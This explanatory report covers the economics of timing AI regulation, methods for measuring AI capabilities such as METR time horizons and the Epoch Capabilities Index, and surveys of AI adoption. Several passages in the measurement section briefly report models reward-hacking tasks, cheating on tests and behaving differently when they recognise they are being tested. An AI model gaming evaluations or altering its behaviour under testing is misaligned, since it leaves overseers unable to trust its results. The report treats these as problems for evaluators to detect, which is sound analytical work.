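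Regulation can be irreversible too. A factory that installs pollution filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the economist Robert Pindyck modelled a permanent policy whose whole cost is unrecoverable, while estimates of the harm keep changing. Without uncertainty, a government should act once the harm prevented equals the cost. Uncertainty multiplies this threshold by γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where r is the yearly discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates from year to year. At r = 4% and σ = 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the break-even level. At σ = 40%, it should wait until the harm is about 3.7 times that level.

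The result depends heavily on the policy being permanent, so that adopting it commits society to all the future costs. It also assumes that a short delay adds only a little pollution. The first assumption doesn't fit an AI rule that the government can repeal, and the second doesn't fit an AI model that a company is about to release and can't take back.

Which irreversibility matters more therefore depends on the case. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) reviewed research on climate change and found that several studies, including Pindyck's own, favoured weaker or later emissions cuts because the unrecoverable costs of the cuts mattered more. Studies that allowed for a catastrophe could favour earlier and stricter cuts, but only if its likelihood depended strongly on how much greenhouse gas had accumulated. Similarly, the case for restricting AI early depends on whether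 a restriction would make a disaster less likely. That case is weaker if a developer in another country would soon release an equally dangerous model, because the domestic rule would then prevent less harm.

The cost of control can also rise while a regulator waits. This is part of the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but few people then know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that evidence of a serious AI risk may arrive only when intervention costs more or works less well. In the invented case, suppose that businesses build their products around the flaw-finding models, so that a late rule costs £45 million instead of £30 million.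 Waiting would then be worthwhile only if less than about 25% of the harm occurred during the wait, down from 48%.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether a regulator should slow a technology while learning about it depends on where the information comes from. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann contrast offshore oil, where a company may have to drill to discover whether a field is worth exploiting, with medicinal plants, which biologists can study without clearing the forest. When only development produces the information, the case for some development is stronger. How much development this justifies depends on how soon further development stops producing useful information. If a few wells are enough to show whether the oil is worth extracting, the need for information doesn't justify drilling the whole coast.

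Researchers can answer some questions about AI before a model is released, but others only once people use it. Testers can check before release whether a model finds software flaws, but researchers cannot learn how years of chatbot use affect schoolchildren unless some children use chatbots. They may still learn nearly as much from a trial in 50 schools as from use in every school.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a case where society learns by waiting. Industries can adopt a technology that raises growth but may cause a disaster, after which some of them cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. In one illustration, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, the average wait if one is coming is 20 years, and each industry has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The best path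 reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption is slower for the more powerful technology because the model assumes that it does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong.

Learning in this model is so slow that, with these numbers, 20 years without a disaster lowers the probability only from 20% to about 8%. This is a reason to look for faster sources of evidence, but the model assumes that neither research nor wider use can speed up learning. Joshua Gans dropped the assumption about wider use in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He found that faster adoption is generally better if regulators discover harms by watching real use, because it reveals the harms sooner, and that the case for it is stronger when adoption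 is reversible.

These results are consistent. The prospect of learning favours a more cautious first step when a bolder step would reduce the value of later information, a general condition given in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009). An irreversible release reduces that value because it leaves fewer choices that the information could improve. A reversible pilot can increase it by producing information that would not otherwise exist.

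*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by use. It favours a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, and the company can go as slowly as it likes below it. The paper proves that this policy gives society the best worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn in private and a wide range of possible motives. It is also the only such policy that the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which would be difficult for a model that anyone can download.

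### When nobody trusts the probabilities

All these calculations start from a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI risk probabilities have no sound basis. Acemoglu and Lensman, for example, got their 20% by taking a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubling it to allow for lesser disasters. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator also needs its own starting probability, even though it does not need to know what the company knows.

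Often, though, the regulator needs only a range. In the invented case, the rule breaks even when the chance of the hazard is 37.5%. If officials' estimates run from 2% to 30%, they all oppose the rule and don't need to settle who is right. If the estimates run from 10% to 70%, officials disagree about what to do now but would agree after the test. A positive result would raise the lowest estimate to 47% and the highest to 95%, both above the break-even point. A negative result would lower them to about 2% and 34%, both below it. The test would have the same effect on any starting estimate between about 7% and 73%. People who disagree widely can therefore still agree to pay for the test, and can decide in advance how to respond to each result.

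A regulator can also compare options without knowing the probability of the hazard. One method is to calculate each option's regret, which is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been with full knowledge. Having no rule has a regret of 50 if the hazard is real, because the regulator loses 100 when it could have lost 50. Having the rule has a regret of 30 if there is no hazard. Following an early test has an average regret of 10 if the hazard is real and 3 if it is not. Before counting the price of the test, following it is the safest choice for a regulator that does not know whether the hazard is real.

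These methods need less information, but still some. The break-even probability of 37.5% assumes a harm of £100 million. If the rule still prevents 80% of the harm, that probability rises to 75% when the harm is £50 million and falls below 4% when it is £1 billion. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies the rule, so no imperfect test could change the decision. Winter and Bullock answer that AI could also prevent catastrophes such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the potential benefits may be just as large.

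The test's accuracy is another weak point, particularly because some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. If this reduced the detection rate from 80% to 40%, the test's value would fall from 5.6 to 1.6, assuming a 20% chance of the hazard. Where there is some record of past harm, as with fraud or flaws in widely used software, rough ranges are still often enough to show which studies are worth doing.

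### A procedure for ranking unknowns

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost any amount to prepare for AI that could transform society, even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a given measure will be wasted. But they also point out that it takes years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing. A government that ignored the financial cost would still have to decide what its few experts should study first. A regulator could rank the candidates in six steps:

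1. List the decisions it may have to make, the options for each and the date by which it must choose. Find the break-even point between the leading options.
2. For each unknown, take the lowest and highest plausible answers. If both lead to the same choice, and so does everything in between, set the unknown aside.
3. Ask how far a study could reduce the uncertainty. As the OECD chapter notes, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.
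4. Estimate what the result would be worth if it arrived today. If it would help with several decisions, add the values together. Then subtract the cost of the study, including the experts' time.
5. Reduce the value for any harm that would occur, and any rise in the cost of acting, before the result arrives. Check whether a temporary rule would do better than waiting.
6. Start with the study that has the highest net value, and rank the rest again when the result comes in.

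Here are three possible studies for the invented case at a 20% chance of the hazard, in millions of pounds:

| Study | Value if immediate | Value when it arrives | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test with 80% detection and 10% false alarms | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Conclusive study that arrives after 40% of the harm | 10 | 3.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Study of whether the rule would cost 25 or 35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

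The quick test comes first even though it makes mistakes, because the conclusive study loses most of its value through delay. The regulator should not add the two values, since both studies answer the same question and the first result would leave less for the second to resolve. The third study is worthless at present because the rule would be worth imposing only if it cost less than 16. But at a 40% chance of the hazard, the rule would be worth imposing at a cost of 25 and not at 35. If those two costs were equally likely, the study would be worth 1.5, which is more than its price.

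## Measuring what AI systems can do

The quick test in the invented case was worth running because the regulator knew how often it would be wrong. Testers of real AI systems seldom know a test's error rate in advance, so they have to estimate it along with the score. An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's capabilities or behaviour. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to different systems.

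### From tasks to a score

METR, a research non-profit, measures how well AI systems handle long software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which begins with choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must make sense to someone who doesn't know the project, and a program must be able to check the result. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The new set had 228 tasks, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

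The next step is to measure how long people take on the same tasks. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

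A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks until failures no longer come from faults in the setup. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process.

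A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Automatic filters and human reviewers look for reward hacks, where the model got a pass without really doing the task, and METR corrects those scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR estimates the error by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and runs and recalculating the result each time. The spread of these results gives a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the original result might have changed with a different set of similar tasks.

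### METR's time horizon

METR reports each model's result as a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The curve falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. METR (2026) gave the formula in March. With logarithms to base 2, the probability p of success on a task of length t is:

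p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.7. Each halving of the task length then adds 0.7 to the natural logarithm of the odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Reaching 80% therefore takes about two halvings (1.39/0.7), which shortens the task from 27 hours to about 7.

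| Task length for a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 54 hours | 33% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 13.5 hours | 67% |
| 7 hours | 80% |
| 3.4 hours | 89% |
| 17 minutes | 99% |

A business that wants an agent to work unsupervised will care most about the last rows. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

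The percentages are averages over tasks that may be easy or impossible for a given model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. These models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

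If the trend continues, horizons will grow about tenfold in a year. At the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025, they would grow only about threefold. A regulator that relied on the older figure would prepare test tasks of about 90 hours for late 2027, when it would need tasks of about 270 hours.

### How reliable the horizon is

Early in 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, leaving few long ones to show where it would fail. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set, which is partly why the new set has longer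 tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every human time by the same percentage, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth from one model to the next would be unchanged. An error that varied with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short and METR would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

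The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Equal growth in the horizon does not always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

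METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, whereas experienced staff rely on knowledge of the project that no test supplies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons predicted from benchmarks with two developers' internal figures. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because some of the work staff give an agent may be impossible, and because Naam derived the predictions by converting scores on a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

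### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve, so a test from 2023 may be useless for comparing models in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, addresses this by combining many benchmarks (41 in mid-2026) into one scale. Suppose model A took only an old, easy test and model C took only a new, hard one. Their scores are not directly comparable, but if model B took both tests, its results show how much harder the new one is.

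The index extends this reasoning to all the models and benchmarks at once. The Epoch AI methodology gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This curve is the same kind as METR's, but it bases difficulty on the AI systems' own results instead of human working time. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets an estimate with a 90% interval.

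Two of the benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the expected score rises from 25% for a model at 140 to 72% for one at 150. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the expected score rises from 39% to 59% between the same two models. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

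A single scale makes sense only if different benchmarks rank models in a similar order, and they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks on different subjects, the median was still 0.68. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests that a long, continuous series of scores could also reveal a sudden acceleration, such as one that might occur if AI systems took over AI research.

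Combining the scores hides uneven abilities. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both. A model with an ordinary index score could also be unusually good at chemistry. Nguyen and Fithian add that the index gives up the time horizon's main advantage, a unit that people can understand. A score of 150 is harder for an official to picture than a 27-hour task.

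### How a score can mislead

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include test questions. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's 100 questions, but has also memorised the answers to 20 of them. It gets all 20 right, along with half of the other 80, and scores 60% instead of 50%.

Comparing results on public and private questions can help detect contamination. When METR left out its public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the tasks. Most of the difference came from a few optimisation problems, and the model was generally strong at that type of work, so METR suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a handful of tasks could affect the result. A gap between public and private scores is therefore a reason to investigate,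 but not proof of contamination.

A score can also be too low because the testers did not try hard enough. On the same tasks, METR measured a horizon of 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o with its old testing software and 6 minutes with its new software. The number of attempts matters even more. If a model breaks into a test system on 20% of its attempts, an attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. To interpret a score, a regulator needs to know the budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

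Some benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A "software engineering" benchmark may check only whether code passes a set of automatic tests. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on such tests.

A benchmark is saturated when models answer nearly every question correctly. By Epoch AI's formula, a model at 170 on the index would be expected to score 99.4% on ARC-AGI and one at 175 would be expected to score 99.8%, a difference that a few ambiguous questions could hide. On a new benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 172, the same models would be expected to score about 40% and 65%.

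Scores are also unreliable when a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

A model can pass every safety test and still fail often enough to matter. Suppose it refuses a dangerous request in all n test runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which equals 5% when pn is about 3. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million such requests. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

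Even this assumes that each run is independent and resembles real use. If the 300 runs were six attempts at each of 50 requests, and the model always responded to a given request the same way, there would be only 50 independent results and the limit would be 6%. People who deliberately look for a weakness may find failures even more often.

### Keeping the questions secret

Governments can avoid some of these problems by writing new questions and keeping them private. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

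Scale AI developed a more specialised test, DualChem, with CAISSI, the AI testing centre at NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department. Experts selected its 600 chemistry questions, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. For instance, the process for making a useful material may also work for a dangerous one. Scale AI tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

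The test also examined safeguards. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. The researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

DualChem is less informative about uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. A correct answer gives no uplift to a chemist who already knows it, and perhaps little to a beginner who cannot act on it. To measure uplift directly, researchers need a trial with volunteers, as in the earlier chatbot example.

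Keeping test questions secret has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot check the questions for mistakes, and a question may leak whenever testers send it to a company's servers. For its private tasks, METR uses only services that do not retain the data. Secret questions also eventually become too easy, so their owners have to keep writing harder ones.

### Can AI agents do open-ended research?

Developers can train models most easily on tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model for each success, and it can check answers to coding and mathematics problems without human help. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

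CRUX's open-ended projects are tasks of that kind. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the first experiment, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention.

The second assignment was to do AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed in character. Because the findings were not public, the agents could not have looked them up or memorised them.

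An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 for model usage, separate funds for experiments and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. In one project, the agent tested a few possible signals and, when none worked, concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap".

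The agents did much better at the engineering. They fixed faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with almost no help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents failed mainly through poor judgement. They gave up their more ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying another approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

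Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold to check whether the original software had caused the problems. The new agent had most of the same problems, but it managed its budget differently and spent all $3,000 in just over two days.

The evidence is still limited. It covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, which they disclosed as a possible source of bias. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research. Developers have since released more capable models, so the results describe only what some leading agents could do in mid-2026.

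METR found a similar weakness in November. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Kapoor and colleagues believe the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing, and they plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If later agents write papers that reviewers accept, the gap will have been temporary.

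### Which test a regulator should use

An official with a small budget could start with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which costs little to consult and helps identify the new models that most need testing. The index cannot show whether a model is dangerous in a particular field. Finding that out requires a specialised test with secret questions, such as DualChem for chemistry.

Time horizons help regulators decide how often to repeat the tests. At their present rate of growth, a regulator that tests only once a year will often rely on badly outdated results.

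Open-ended evaluations are the most expensive, because experts may need days to judge one piece of work. They are most useful when a regulator's decision depends on whether an agent can complete a whole project, including parts nobody has specified. For example, a benchmark might show that a model can find a weakness in a program. An open-ended exercise on an isolated copy of a company's network could show whether the model can also choose a target, recover from mistakes and reach the data.

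When a test checks whether an AI agent can reach certain data without help, success is stronger evidence than failure. Success shows that the agent has the capability under those conditions, but after a failure, an attempt with a better scaffold, a larger budget or the next model might still succeed. The regulator should therefore ask a different team with more resources to try again before relying on a failed attempt to rule out a danger.

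## Measuring who uses AI, how much and for what

A test can show that a model can do a job, but not how many people use it for that job. Statistical agencies usually measure use by the adoption rate, the percentage of firms or people that use AI. At the end of 2025, three surveys of the American economy found rates of 18%, 41% and 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the surveys for the Federal Reserve and found that they mostly measure different things.

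In the US, 18% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. Among workers, 41% said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for work. Based on executives' answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, an estimated 78% of the labour force works for an employer that uses AI.

### Counting firms or counting workers

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers, and these large firms are the most likely to use AI. The share of firms that use AI is therefore much lower than the share of workers whose employer uses it.

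In a hypothetical economy, 10 firms have 500 workers each and 90 firms have 10 workers each. If 60% of the large firms and 15% of the small ones adopt AI, the adopters are 6 large firms and, on average, 13.5 small ones, or 19.5% of all firms. But those firms employ 3,000 + 135 = 3,135 of the 5,900 workers, or about 53%.

Working for an adopting firm doesn't mean using AI. Suppose 40% of the workers at these firms use it, and 30% of those users do so every day:

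| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 19.5% of firms |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 53% of workers |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 21% of workers |
| Workers who use AI every day | 6% of workers |

An official could quote any of these as "AI adoption". The last is the most relevant to how much work might be changing, and the second is the most relevant to how many people could start using AI quickly.

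Weighting firms by employment explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's figure and the Atlanta survey's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that this weighting raised the rate of AI use in the Census Bureau's survey from 18% to 32%. Allen suggests other causes for the gap. Census respondents may count only substantial uses of AI, and 10–11% say they don't know whether their firm uses it. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use because it makes their firm look efficient.

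AI adoption can be widespread even when use is light. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

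### How the wording changes the answer

Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A manufacturer that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

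The effect of the new wording varied by industry, so analysts cannot make the old figures comparable by multiplying them all by 1.7. By Allen's figures, the rate rose by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. The change also created a break in the data series. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the business payments company Ramp, reports that a Census economist opposed the new wording because it would end the Bureau's ability to track growth since 2023. Ramp supported it because office work is an important use of AI.

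The old wording had already misled some researchers into concluding that American firms were adopting AI slowly. They wondered why so many workers used AI when so few employers did. Economists at the St. Louis Fed think the question's wording explains most of this gap. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks whether firms use any of eight AI technologies for any purpose. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. If the same ratio held in the United States, the American rate in early 2025 would have been about 34% instead of 7%.

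The new question still produced a figure of 17%, half of what was projected. Part of the difference may come from Eurostat's list, which can remind respondents of tools, such as speech recognition, that they wouldn't think of when asked about AI in general. The projection may also be wrong, because American firms may not divide their AI use the way European firms do.

A second change followed within a year. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). From 19 October the Census Bureau therefore asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and added that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, noted that the Bureau had also replaced its examples of technologies, such as machine learning, with examples of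 uses, such as marketing, coding and customer service.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports a national rate of 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one. The rate had risen by about 0.55 percentage points per survey over the previous two months, and on that trend it would have reached 25.7% by the second survey with the new name. The shortfall of 0.7 points is too small to interpret, because with about 20,000 responses the margin of error in one survey is at least 0.6 points. The new name and the more concrete examples could also have offset each other, if the unfamiliar name discouraged some firms from answering yes while the examples reminded others of tools they used.

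The measured share of AI users also depends on the period a survey asks about. A firm that uses AI on one random day each month has about a 47% chance of having used it in the last two weeks, but will certainly count as a user over a year. A longer period includes people who tried AI once as well as the regular users that a short period would count.

### The newest figures

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects official surveys from its members. It found that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. The 2025 rate was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones. Eurostat's figures for firms with at least 10 employees are similar, at 8.1%, 13.5% and 20% for the same years, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

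Later national data suggest that these figures are already too low. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistical office. Two months before that release, the industry association Bitkom put the rate at 57% in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026).

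Bitkom surveyed only firms with 20 or more employees, according to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026). If half of the firms in the official survey have 10 to 19 employees, the size limit alone could explain the gap only if AI use among those smaller firms were as low as 17%. AI use is unlikely to drop that steeply among smaller firms if Germany resembles the United States, where Willison's chart shows 22.1% for firms with 10 to 19 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. The two surveys probably also differ in their questions or in which firms chose to reply.

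The technology policy institute ITIF (2026) cites OECD data showing that 36.8% of individuals used generative AI in 2025. The rate was over 75% among students and 14% among people aged 55 to 75.

| Source of the figure | Population | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, tabulated by Kent Applied | US employers of any size | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| OECD | Firms in member countries with data | 2025 | 20.2% |
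| Eurostat, reported by The Sofia Globe | EU firms with at least 10 employees | 2025 | 20% |
| Destatis | German firms with at least 10 employees | 2026 | 37% |
| Bitkom | German firms with at least 20 employees | 2026 | 57% |
| Worker survey, reported by Allen | US workers, generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| OECD, cited by ITIF | Individuals, generative AI for any purpose | 2025 | 36.8% |

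Surveys that recruit respondents online can overstate AI use. An OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms found that 61% used AI, compared with 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized ones in official data. The organisers recruited through online platforms, so firms comfortable with technology were more likely to take part, Inc. Arabia reported. Of the firms that used AI, 76% used only basic tools for isolated tasks.

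Payment records don't depend on how survey questions are worded. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. The data come from Ramp, so they cover its customers rather than a random sample of firms. Payment records also miss the use of free chatbots and count subscriptions that nobody uses.

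### How developers classify conversations

Surveys are poor at showing what people use AI for, because few respondents can remember a month of requests. Developers have the requests themselves, but these can include medical questions, business plans and confessions. Researchers at Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in the conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

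Clio first uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see that many people asked for help with job applications, but not who they were or where they had applied. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

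The Anthropic Economic Index uses this system to match conversations to a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. It also sorts them into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. In August 2025, 49% of conversations in Anthropic's chat application were automation and 47% were augmentation. Three months later, the figures were 45% and 52%. Among businesses that connected their own software to the model, automation made up 77% in August, so the share of automation depends heavily on the product.

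When people switch products, it can also look as if they want different things from AI. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations in its chat application over three months, partly because programmers had moved to tools outside the application. Anyone who saw only the chat data might have thought that AI was becoming less important for programming.

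OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), classified about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details, a model assigned each message to a category, and no researcher read the messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft email, in 40%. About 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

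Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but more than a third of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The two products attract different people, so neither figure represents AI use in general.

Automatic classification introduces errors that a large sample does not reduce. Suppose 27% of messages concern work, and the model correctly labels 90% of those but also wrongly labels 10% of the others as work. It will report 0.27 × 90% + 0.73 × 10%, or 31.6%. If the developer has measured both error rates by comparing the model's labels with human ones, it can recover the true share:

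true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The corrected share here is (31.6 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 27%. OpenAI's researchers compared their model's labels with human labels on public conversations. A regulator would need the error rates along with the results, and new error rates whenever the developer changed the labelling model.

### Gaps in the usage data

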